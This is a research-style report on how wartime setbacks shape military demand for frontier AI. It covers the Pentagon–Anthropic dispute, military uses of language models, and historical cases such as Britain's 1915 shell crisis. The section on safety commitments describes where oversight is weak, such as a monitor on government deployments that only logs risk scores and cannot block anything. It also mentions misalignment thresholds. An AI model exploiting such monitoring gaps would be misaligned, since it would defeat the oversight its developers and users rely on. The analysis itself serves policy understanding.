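# How battlefield setbacks drive military demand for frontier AI and put pressure on civilian AI developers

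## What counts as a battlefield setback, and what AI developers have promised

When a war goes badly, governments often turn to new technology and to the civilian firms that make it. Britain did so in 1915, when its guns ran short of shells, and Ukraine has done so with drones since Russia's invasion of 2022. The newest of these firms are AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. They have made public promises about how they test their models and what customers may do with them. In February 2026 the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped two of its limits on military use. Four days later the United States went to war with Iran. The war may have had less to do with the demand than the timing suggests.

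### Setbacks

A battlefield setback is a defeat, a costly stalemate, heavy losses or a shortage of weapons that leaders see as threatening the war effort. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The Western Front was a stalemate from late 1914 to early 1918, when the trench lines barely moved. Britain suffered heavy losses on 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, with some 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing. Ukraine ran short of shells in early 2024, and its gunners rationed them while Russian guns fired several times as many.

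The definition includes what leaders believe because ministers act on their picture of a war, which may be wrong. Those beliefs can be hard to establish, because officials who want money or new powers have reason to exaggerate difficulties, and generals who fear dismissal have reason to play them down. Alarm recorded in letters and minutes at the time is therefore better evidence than alarm recalled in a memoir.

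A war counts as a setback only if it involves a defeat, stalemate, loss or shortage. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but that alone is not enough to count the war as a setback.

### Frontier AI and what armed forces do with it

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of pledges by AI developers, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. "General-purpose" means that one model can translate a document, write software and answer questions about a photograph without separate training for each. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, instead sets a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations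 in training, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no such threshold because the boundary moves with the technology.

For military purposes, frontier AI is better defined as the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an army that wants it has to keep buying new models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it was a mistake to have relied on one model when the leading model may change every month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

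Armed forces used narrower kinds of AI long before language models existed. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets on it. Language models, added later, let analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In news reports, "AI" may mean either computer-vision models or language models.

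Intelligence analysis is the clearest use. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists it first among the military's uses of Claude, the model made by Amodei's company, Anthropic. Much of this work is reading. During the Iran war, technical staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that picked out the diplomatic cables affecting access to bases and airspace. Another tool summarised the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds. That used to take four or five people hours, the command's chief data and AI officer said in an interview for Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). He was describing his own programme, but language models do this kind of task well.

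Planning is closely related. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed courses of action and carried parts of one forward in the same program. The scenario was invented, but CSIS finds it consistent with what a former Maven official has since described.

Accounts of target selection appear to conflict. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and recommends no targets itself. Reading "the system" as Maven rather than Claude resolves much of the disagreement. Pentagon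 policy still requires a human to select every target, but neither account establishes how much a model's summary influences that person's choice. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* who credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, though outsiders cannot check the figure.

In cyber operations, the military wants the strongest model available, whoever made it. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, described building infrastructure that can swap one model for another, including Chinese models. He ruled out letting such tools run with no human involved. There is less public evidence about the military's use of AI to write code. Michael has praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for programming,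 but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed that AI agents write Maven's software.

Most military users probably use AI for more routine work. Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026.

### The layers of a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's promise to limit how it builds, tests and releases its models, or how customers use them. These commitments fall into four layers, which differ in what it would take to remove them.

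Some of the limits are technical, built into the model itself. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and a customer cannot turn off this behaviour by ignoring a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Trained behaviour is an imperfect limit because models do not always behave as their developers intended, and it lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. A developer can also train a different version for a different customer, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, a tailored family of models that national security agencies use.

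Anthropic monitors the commercial version of Claude with software outside the model that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes. Developers can learn a lot this way. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. On Claude Gov, which the U.S. government uses, the monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Monitoring is therefore a technical limit only where the developer controls the computers that run the model.

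OpenAI built its Pentagon deal around that point. As described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers (small models that screen requests and answers), and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. If the deal works as described, OpenAI has a stronger technical position than Anthropic had, but the public has only OpenAI's description to go on.

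A usage policy is a set of contract terms that limit what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the court called them "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A usage policy is therefore a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it and the developer finds out, the developer can end the contract or sue.

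OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on rules the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. The published text supports this for one directive, which it cites by date, but its general reference to law, regulation and policy is undated.

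The last layer is the safety framework, a developer's published plan for testing models before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these plans as "if-then commitments". The developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, help with cyber attacks, automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

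Safety frameworks are developers' promises about their own conduct, and for most of their short history only reputation held developers to them. SB 53 now requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with one. But a California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists lawful federal government activity among the exemptions, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* leaves military uses out of its scope. The rules for testing are therefore weakest for the uses a wartime customer would push for most. The hacking ability that safety frameworks treat as a hazard also makes a model more attractive to Cyber Command. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and the National Security Agency was among the few organizations with access.

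### How states get what civilians make

A state that wants a civilian product has six main ways to get it, or to punish a firm that will not supply it. From mildest to harshest they are:

1. Purchase. The state pays and the firm agrees to the terms. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million in all with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, by the count in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from a London defence institute.
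2. Persuasion. Officials appeal to patriotism, or mention that competitors have been more helpful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that his other vendors had never raised its concerns.
3. Priority orders. The firm must fill the government's order before those of its other customers. In the United States this power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950.
4. Compulsory contracts. The state decides that the firm will supply it, and on what terms.
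5. Exclusion from contracts. The state bars the firm from government work and sometimes leans on other companies to drop it. The American form is the supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security.
6. Seizure. The state takes over the plant and runs it, as President Truman tried to do with the steel mills in 1952.

Exclusion fits this scale poorly because it gets the state nothing. It works as a threat beforehand and as a warning to other suppliers afterwards. The district court concluded that the officials who excluded Anthropic wanted to make a public example of it. States also do not move up the scale one step at a time. Within about eight months, the Pentagon bought from Anthropic, argued with it, threatened it with compulsion and excluded it.

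### Institutional buffers

An institutional buffer is a law, court, agency, contract or established practice that slows or limits what a state can demand of civilians in wartime. Some buffers are only procedural requirements, but these can matter. The statute that Hegseth first used requires a defense secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and notify Congress before excluding a supplier. In August 2026 the district court held that Hegseth had violated the statute, and the department conceded procedural errors.

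Courts do not always protect AI developers from government pressure. Hegseth's department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Earlier in the case, the same court had stressed its reluctance to override the department "during an active military conflict". Judges can defer to a government at war whether or not the war is going badly, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a setback.

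### Cause, speed or excuse

In each case from 1915 to 2026, the setback may have caused the state's demand, or it may only have sped up or excused a demand that already existed. The first evidence to check is the dates. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in the fall of 2025, months before the Iran war, so no setback in that war can have caused the demand. Combat can still speed up the adoption of tools that are already available. For example, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, said that necessity had spurred his service to apply machine learning in the Iran war, according to Seck's *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026).

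Dates alone will not settle every case, because a state may make a demand before a setback and change it afterward. For example, a ministry that made a request in peacetime may later issue an order. The relevant comparison is what the state wanted, and what it was willing to do to get it, before and after news of the setback.

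## Do defeats make armies adopt new technology? The theories and their evidence

Political scientists have debated since the 1980s what makes armies change, and they disagree about how much defeat matters. Most of them study military innovation, meaning a major change in how an armed force fights, not just in what equipment it buys. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for the US Army, gives the example of Iraq, which in 1990 had a formidable stock of tanks, helicopters and missiles but lacked the training, tactics and maintenance to use them well. A government can order a weapon within weeks of a defeat, but its army may need years to learn to fight with it. The order affects civilian firms first, so a setback can put heavy pressure on them even if it changes the army very little.

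### Politicians or officers?

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared the German Blitzkrieg, British air defence and French defensive doctrine between the world wars. He thought that armies, left alone, rarely change. *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains why. A mistake in battle can kill soldiers and lose the war, and a settled way of fighting holds the army together in the confusion. On the eve of a war, even a poor doctrine that everyone knows may be better than none. In peacetime nobody can prove the doctrine wrong, because exercises are expensive and only loosely resemble battle.

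A military service can break its bureaucratic habits after a defeat, or when civilian leaders who fear a rival state force it to change, usually with help from a few maverick officers with technical knowledge. Posen found that the balance of power, meaning how states respond to one another's strength, explained his cases better than bureaucratic habits did. Fear of a rival can arise without a defeat, as in Britain, which had been on the winning side in the previous war but built its air defences in the 1930s because it expected German bombers.

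Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) drew mostly on American cases and came to nearly the opposite view. He argued that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation, and that civilians have little influence on it. Change begins when senior officers form a new idea of how to win the next war, which he called a theory of victory. They have to persuade their own service and then create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting, so the process takes as long as those officers take to rise. Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (2017) explains that war changes this process, because combat gives quick feedback and casualties open positions for new people. But leaders learn from the feedback only if they measure the right thing, and an army that has misunderstood its strategic goal may get better at something that does not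 help it win.

Posen's account suggests that after a setback, ministers will step in and push a reluctant service to change. Rosen's suggests that little will change unless officers were already working on an idea, in which case the setback may remove obstacles to it.

Isaacson and colleagues tested hypotheses from both camps on the armies of Israel from 1948 to 1982, North Vietnam from 1965 to 1970, and Bolivia and Paraguay in the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935. They found that serious outside threats, a cohesive society and senior officers who championed new methods were useful signs that an army would innovate, but that recent failure was only a possible sign.

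The Israeli army appears to have learned from failure, but it has also changed after success. In the 1973 war, Egyptian and Syrian forces used Soviet missiles to do great damage to Israeli tanks and aircraft. Israel then rebuilt its army around tanks, infantry and artillery working together. It had no independent artillery brigades in 1973 and fifteen by 1982. In 1956, by contrast, one armoured brigade attacked ahead of schedule, against orders, and took most of central Sinai in a day. The chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, then argued for more armour.

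The bigger weakness is that all three cases are successes. Without a defeated army that carried on as before for comparison, the cases cannot show whether defeat makes change more likely. The theory that armies resist change also has an internal problem. Its supporters expect innovation after failure, but they also expect it from organisations with "slack" (spare money and people), which tend to be successful. Unless they can say when each applies, the theory will fit almost any army that changes.

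### Change that starts in the field

In 2006 the analyst Adam Grissom sorted the field into four schools, which Griffin (2017) describes in *Military Innovation Studies*. The first follows Posen and studies relations between civilians and soldiers. The second studies rivalry between army, navy and air force, the third studies rivalry between branches of a single service, as Rosen did, and the fourth studies military culture. Grissom objected that all four mostly studied change from the top down and largely neglected changes that soldiers make on their own.

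The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan provide plenty of mixed evidence. Soldiers under fire improvise quickly, but Griffin cites research by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan which suggests that good local fixes can reduce the pressure on the army as a whole to learn. Nina Kollars found something similar with gun trucks, ordinary lorries that soldiers armed and armoured themselves. Informal networks solved the immediate problem without producing permanent change.

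Ukraine may be an exception. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian officer, argues in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the limits Rosen described on how fast armies innovate belong to an industrial age. Ukrainian units began using commercial drones as a stopgap, and in February 2024, about two years after the full-scale invasion, the state made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. Zhuiko attributes this speed to mortal danger, constant feedback from the front and cheap commercial technology. Because all three were present at once, the case cannot show how much the danger contributed by itself.

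### When innovation makes an army worse

Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and reported finding none. Posen had been more careful. Christopher Tuck, a strategist at King's College London, quotes Posen's warning that neither innovation nor stability should be valued for its own sake. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, developed that warning into a theory in his dissertation, *Military Magic*.

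Kuo's theory is about peacetime. A service faces what he calls a "wicked mismatch" when its duties grow while its money and manpower shrink. Its officers then gamble on a new capability that promises to do much more with much less, and they cut older capabilities to pay for it. Because they are desperate, they overrate thin evidence and begin the change before anyone has properly tested it. War then exposes both the weakness of the new capability and the loss of the old ones.

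Kuo's main test is armoured warfare. Between the wars, the British army came to believe that tanks could win battles almost by themselves, although its own exercises suggested otherwise. In 1927 an experimental mechanised force failed to take high ground because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1934 infantry used mines and anti-tank guns to cut off a mobile force's retreat and defeated it. Kuo shows how the enthusiasts explained such results away. Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known military writer of the day, said that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, and the Royal Tank Corps blamed the losing commander. The last armoured division designed before the war had a single infantry battalion, where four later became standard. Germany's army, which had a narrower task and expected to rearm, added tanks to its existing infantry and artillery methods.

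The two approaches met in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. British tanks repeatedly charged screens of hidden anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery support, and for sixteen months the results were mostly dismal. The army improved when it returned to the methods of 1918, with rehearsed infantry assaults behind heavy, carefully timed shellfire. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, General Montgomery told his medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The army suffered 13,110 in the battle, which was Britain's first lasting victory on land in the war.

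Other things had changed by then, including the supply of men and tanks, and Kuo accepts that the outcomes of battles have several causes. But the British had a large advantage in tanks in late 1941 too, and still relieved the besieged port of Tobruk only with heavy losses. In this case the reckless innovation came in peacetime, and the defeats helped the army by making it give up a new idea for an old one, so the case does not show that defeat leads to reckless innovation. Applying the theory to wartime demands therefore requires the further assumption that defeat also encourages wishful thinking and skipped tests. These seem at least as likely after a lost battle as in a budget crisis, but combat also exposes a bad idea much faster than an exercise does.

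### Armenia and Azerbaijan

The two wars over Nagorno-Karabakh look like an example of a loser learning more than a winner. The first ended in 1994 with Armenian forces holding Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, and all or part of seven surrounding districts. Azerbaijan spent much of the next quarter-century rearming, largely with oil money. It bought Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over a battlefield and dive on a target, and later Turkish Bayraktar drones. In autumn 2020 it won back most of the lost land in 44 days. It flew old An-2 biplanes without crews to draw fire from Armenian air defences and reveal their positions. Israel had used decoy drones similarly against Syria in 1982.

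Armenia changed much less. According to *A Failure to Innovate* (2022), from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, the root cause of its defeat was flawed doctrine inherited from the Soviet Union. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Azerbaijan inherited the same doctrine. Armenia had also been warned in April 2016, when Azerbaijan took a little ground and used its loitering munitions in four days of fighting. Yet four years later, much of Armenia's air defence still consisted of Soviet systems poorly suited to small drones.

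The pair shows that a defeated state can stay motivated for a generation, and that a small setback can fail to prompt change in a state that thinks itself the winner. It cannot show that defeat caused Azerbaijan's rearmament, because Azerbaijan also had about three times Armenia's population, an oil boom that began a decade after its defeat, and Turkey as a patron. Without the oil, the same defeat might not have led to rearmament. The comparison also starts from a famous comeback, so it leaves out defeated states that never recovered. Isolating the effect of defeat would require comparing many losers, including poor ones without allies, with countries that had similar means and had not lost.

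When 26 years separate a defeat from a victory, the state can buy what it wants on the open market and has little need to coerce anyone. The pressure this report examines arises over shorter intervals, when leaders think they will lose unless they get new technology soon.

### Did haste pay in Iraq?

The American purchase of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq is a case of that kind. By 2006 roadside bombs were the largest single killer of American troops in Iraq, and the Humvee, a light vehicle with a flat underside, gave poor protection even with added armour. Mine-resistant vehicles sit high off the ground on a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast outwards. Marines in western Iraq had urgently requested more than a thousand of them in February 2005, but their headquarters did not act on the request. In May 2007 Robert Gates, who had become defense secretary five months earlier, made them the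 Pentagon's top purchase, and the order then got the highest priority rating. For more than two years, the setback alone had not moved anyone with the power to buy the vehicles. The case fits Posen better than Rosen because a civilian forced the change after the service had stalled.

To save time, the Pentagon bought from several manufacturers at once and overlapped production, testing and delivery. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in 2009 that this had worked, but noted that tests had found problems that needed fixing on vehicles already built. The vehicles were heavy, prone to rolling over and too big for many roads in Afghanistan, where the army soon needed a lighter version. The Pentagon bought about 27,000 in all, at a cost usually estimated at $40 billion to $50 billion.

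Estimates of the lives saved differ widely. Pentagon officials have credited the vehicles with saving as many as 40,000, which is hard to believe. Fewer than 7,000 American troops died from all causes in Iraq and Afghanistan by the end of 2014, so deaths would have had to be about seven times as high without a vehicle that reached Iraq in large numbers only late in 2007. Gates made a more modest claim in his memoir *Duty* (2014), that casualty rates in the vehicles were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared military units as they changed vehicles and reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that replacing the lightest vehicles with moderately armoured ones saved lives at a reasonable price, but that replacing those with mine-resistant ones, at roughly three times the cost, brought no clear further gain.

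The two sides probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Gates compared people inside vehicles, while Rohlfs and Sullivan counted deaths across whole units, and commanders may have sent the safest vehicles down the worst roads. Haste probably saved lives compared with leaving troops in the lightest vehicles, but it probably also led the Pentagon to overspend. Hurrying was fairly safe because the technology was old. Rhodesian and South African engineers had worked out the V-shaped hull in the 1970s, so late testing could uncover bad axles but was unlikely to show that the basic idea was wrong. British armoured doctrine in 1934 was much less settled, so rushing to adopt it would have been riskier.

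### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

A government that commandeers factory capacity in a crisis may not give the power back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew in the twentieth century by a ratchet. In a war or a depression it takes on new powers, and afterwards it gives up only some of them, so it ends up with more power than it would have had without the crisis. Higgs was more interested in the reach of government than in its spending. He thought the lasting change was partly in people's minds, because citizens get used to a power and officials remember how to use it.

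His best evidence is that wartime measures came back in the Depression. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law, and his National Recovery Administration borrowed ideas and people from the board that had run war industry in 1918. Higgs also looked at the depression of the 1890s, a serious crisis in which the government took on hardly any new powers because most leaders still thought it should not. By his own account, then, a crisis produces a ratchet only where people are willing to accept one.

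There are good objections to the ratchet argument. Many emergency powers lapse. Congress let most price controls end in 1946, and the board that had directed American war production closed within months of Japan's surrender. Congress also passed a law in 1976 to wind up old states of emergency. Sweden fought in neither world war but built one of the largest governments in the world, so something other than war must also make states grow, although this objection bears more on spending than on powers. How strong the ratchet looks also depends on whether one lists the measures that survived or those that disappeared. And some of what survives doesn't threaten anyone's freedom. The wartime research office that the United States set up in 1941 measurably affected where Americans invent things, long after it closed.

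For civilian firms, the useful point is that an emergency power can remain law after the emergency ends, even if it is not used constantly, until a later government finds a new use for it. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, is still on the books.

### What the cases can test

These accounts lead to different expectations about what follows a setback, and the historical cases can count for or against each.

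| Account | What to expect after a setback | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Posen | Civilian leaders force something new on a reluctant service | The service asks first, or ministers stay out of it |
| Rosen | Little lasting change unless officers already backed the idea | A service quickly changes how it fights with no prior advocates in its senior ranks |
| Research on field units since Grissom | Soldiers improvise first, and headquarters follows late or never | Headquarters acts before the units ask |
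| Kuo, extended to wartime | Rushed adoption, skipped tests and the loss of older skills | Fast adoption that works and leaves older skills intact |
| Higgs | Powers over firms outlive the war | The powers lapse and stay lapsed |
| Competition between states | Demand follows a rival's progress, with or without a setback | Demand appears only after setbacks |

The account in the last row doesn't require a defeat. Isaacson and colleagues draw it from the theory that states have no world government to protect them, so they must look after themselves and imitate whatever makes their rivals strong. Fear and ambition both drive this imitation, and the pressure is strongest on a country without allies. The historian Richard Overy, reviewing a book on the subject in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024), writes that "catch-up" has been a central element of military affairs for millennia.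 According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar, also of the US Naval War College, doubts the value of rushing because he thinks armies copy and counter new weapons so quickly that the advantage of being first soon disappears.

If competition is the main cause, demands on civilian firms should begin in peacetime and continue after victories. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude, which came before the Iran war, fits this pattern. But competition and defeat are hard to separate once a war is under way, because an army often learns that its rival is ahead when it loses men to the rival's new weapon, as the French and British did at Ypres in April 1915, when the Germans released chlorine gas.

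## Britain, 1915: the shell shortage and the Ministry of Munitions

Britain's shell shortage began months before the failed attacks that turned it into a scandal. In 1914 most European armies held between 1,000 and 1,500 shells for each field gun and expected them to last about six months. *Shells Crisis of 1915* (Strachan, 2016) reports that France ran short within six weeks and that Britain and Germany did so by November, despite Germany's large chemical industry. Once the front stopped moving, railways could supply the guns steadily and gunners had more targets. Gunners also now wanted high explosive, because armies had stocked mainly shrapnel, which sprays bullets over troops in the open but does little to a trench.

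Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, complained that deliveries in late September 1914 allowed each gun seven rounds a day, half of what his guns had been firing. The National Archives (2015) explain from War Office files that the department was badly organised to help him. Major-General Sir Stanley von Donop, the Master General of the Ordnance, stated what the army needed, but a separate contracts branch placed the orders, and von Donop had little power to hurry firms that delivered late.

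### From Aubers Ridge to a new ministry

On 10 March 1915 British and Indian troops broke into the German lines at Neuve Chapelle but could not push on. The four-day battle cost them nearly 13,000 casualties. The attack on Aubers Ridge on 9 May failed completely and cost more than 11,000 casualties in a single day. French blamed a lack of high-explosive shells. He had some reason to, since heavy guns did decide battles on the Western Front, but the explanation also suited him after two defeats. The National Archives call the shells a scapegoat for a larger tactical failure at Neuve Chapelle. Strachan thinks generals were right to say they needed more shells, but that their ever longer bombardments made the shortage worse.

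French gave information about the shell shortage to Charles Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, whose report of 14 May blamed the shortage for the failed attack. He also sent two of his staff to show the same information to David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, and to the Conservative leaders. On 21 May the *Daily Mail* accused Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, of a "grave error".

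By then the Liberal government had fallen. Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, had resigned on 15 May in a quarrel over the naval campaign at the Dardanelles, and two days later the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, agreed to form a coalition with the Conservatives. Strachan says only that the government fell "in part" over shells. The shell scandal better explains why the coalition created a Ministry of Munitions under Lloyd George than why the government fell. Parliament gave the ministry its legal basis on 9 June and passed the Munitions of War Act on 2 July.

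### What the Munitions of War Act did

Ministers had wanted much of what was in the Act before either battle. Employers and unions had been discussing since the autumn of 1914 how to let unskilled workers and women do skilled jobs. In February 1915 a government committee recommended a ban on strikes. In March, a week after Neuve Chapelle, Lloyd George persuaded most of the big unions to accept arbitration and relax their working rules, in what became known as the Treasury Agreement. The agreement had no penalties, and employers could ignore it. Fyfe (1918), in *Employers and Workmen under the Munitions of War Acts*, a handbook for firms and unions, writes that it paved the way for legislation. The shortage had created the demand for these measures, and the spring defeats and the scandal helped ministers make them compulsory.

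The Act let the minister declare a private works a "controlled establishment". The owners kept the factory and went on running it, under these conditions:

- Profits. The firm could keep its average profit from before the war plus one-fifth. The state took the rest.
- Working rules. Any rule or custom that restricted output, such as keeping certain machines for skilled men, lapsed for the duration of the war.
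- Disputes. Strikes and lockouts became illegal across munitions work, and disputes went to arbitration. A striker risked a fine of £5 a day, more than most workers earned in a week, and an employer risked £5 a day for each worker locked out.
- Leaving. A munitions worker who left without a certificate from the employer could not take another munitions job for six weeks.

The House of Commons debated the clauses on 1 July, the day before the bill became law. Hansard (1915), the record of Parliament's debates, contains more than 16,000 words on controlled establishments alone, so members argued about the measure but had very little time to change it.

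### How much of the rise had the War Office already ordered?

British factories made roughly half a million shells in the last five months of 1914, about six million in 1915 and more than 45 million in 1916. By late 1916 they were producing as many shells for the 18-pounder, the army's standard field gun, every three weeks as in the whole of 1914.

Nearly all of the rise in shell supply in 1915 came from War Office orders. Von Donop wrote in 1919 that supply reached 1.2 million shells in October 1915, none of them from ministry orders. He had lost responsibility for shells to the ministry and had a reputation to defend. But Walter Layton, the ministry's director of requirements and statistics, also wrote in 1919 that its orders had produced nothing until the beginning of 1916, and the shell factories it built nothing until that summer. The National Archives point out that the army therefore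 fought the Battle of Loos in autumn 1915, and held its lines into the following spring, with shells the War Office had ordered.

But Von Donop's own figures show that, from April to August 1915, firms delivered fewer shells than they had promised. This was partly because one contractor might have shell cases but no detonators, while another had detonators but no cases. Sir Glyn West, whom the ministry recruited from the arms industry, moved parts to whichever firms were closest to finishing their orders. The ministry also surveyed the country's heavy machinery and shifted some of it from private work. It supplied simpler weapons more quickly. When the commander at Gallipoli urgently requested hand grenades in July 1915, the ministry sent a large batch within a week.

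The ministry thus got some of the shells the War Office had ordered finished sooner, and it was responsible for most of the much larger increase in 1916. Von Donop and his colleagues believed that their reforms would have solved the problem anyway, but they never got the chance to prove it. The episode only partly fits Posen's theory that civilians force change on reluctant soldiers. Civilians did take over the supply department at home, but the army in France had been begging for shells since the autumn of 1914.

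### Silvertown

More shells required more TNT. The army filled most of its new shells with amatol, usually one part TNT to four parts ammonium nitrate, because it was sending the French all it could spare of an older explosive, lyddite. Crude TNT from America and several British works had different impurities and melting points, and all of it had to be purified to one standard. Lord Moulton, a judge who ran the government's explosives supply, was responsible for this. H. A. Humphrey, an engineer who worked for him, described the problem in the *Gas Journal* in 1939, in an account that Greenwich Industrial History's *Silvertown Explosion* (2019) reprints. The best process from before the war was too dangerous for unskilled workers, so Humphrey turned to the chemical company Brunner Mond, which lent him two chemists, including its chief scientist, F. A. Freeth. They soon had a better process,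 and a plant at Rainham proved that it worked.

Brunner Mond also had a spare factory in Silvertown, in the docklands of east London, where it had stopped making caustic soda in 1912. About 3,000 people lived nearby, the nearest workers' cottages were some 200 yards away, and the neighbouring businesses handled oil, varnish and timber. Officials called the firm to a conference on 5 June 1915, and it agreed to convert part of the site. The plant started work that September.

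The evidence that Brunner Mond objected comes from the firm itself, with support from Moulton, who overruled it. In a history published in 1923, when it had a disaster to explain, the firm said that it had strongly resisted such dangerous work in a crowded district and had given way because the need was so urgent. Humphrey, writing in 1939, remembered that the conversion lost the firm trade but mentioned no safety objection. Moulton, who had no reason to help the firm's case, knew of the danger to civilians. He later explained that his department "could see no other way" to get purifying works in time, according to History Workshop's *Silvertown a century on*, which draws on the official inquiry report.

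Accounts differ on how much force the government used. London Museum's *Silvertown 1917* describes an order to Brunner Mond, while Victoria County History's *West Ham* (1973) refers to government pressure. Pressure is more likely, because the conference took place four days before Parliament legislated for the new ministry and nearly a month before the Munitions of War Act, so neither law can have compelled the firm. However, earlier emergency laws, the Defence of the Realm Acts, let the government use private factories, and the firm's directors may well have thought that refusing was pointless.

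Either the ministry or the firm's managers may have dismissed Freeth's warnings about the plant, although his account is often quoted as proof that the ministry ignored them. Writing many years later, he recalled that the process worked but was "manifestly very dangerous", and that he and his colleagues wrote every month to say that the plant would blow up sooner or later, only to hear that it was worth the risk. *The Silvertown Tragedy* (2017), on Historic England's Heritage Calling blog, attributes that reply to the Ministry of Munitions in a bracketed phrase. The fuller quotation in the Victoria County History has Freeth writing to Silvertown, his own company's works, and does not identify who answered.

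The law offered little protection. Because TNT is fairly stable compared with gunpowder, the government had exempted it in 1910 from the Explosives Act of 1875, and so from the Act's planning and safety rules. In 1915 a TNT plant at Ardeer in Scotland exploded, killing one person, and a committee advised ending the exemption, but ministers chose to leave it in place during the shortage.

The shortage explains the choice of Silvertown in June 1915 better than it explains why the plant was still running in January 1917. In November 1915 Brunner Mond began work on a purpose-built plant at Gadbrook in Cheshire, made of steel and concrete and spread along a quarter of a mile for safety. The reprint of Humphrey's article dates Gadbrook's first output to February 1918, which is probably a misprint for 1916, since other accounts have both plants in full production before the explosion. If so, the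 ministry kept the dangerous plant open after it had a safer one, presumably because it wanted the output of both.

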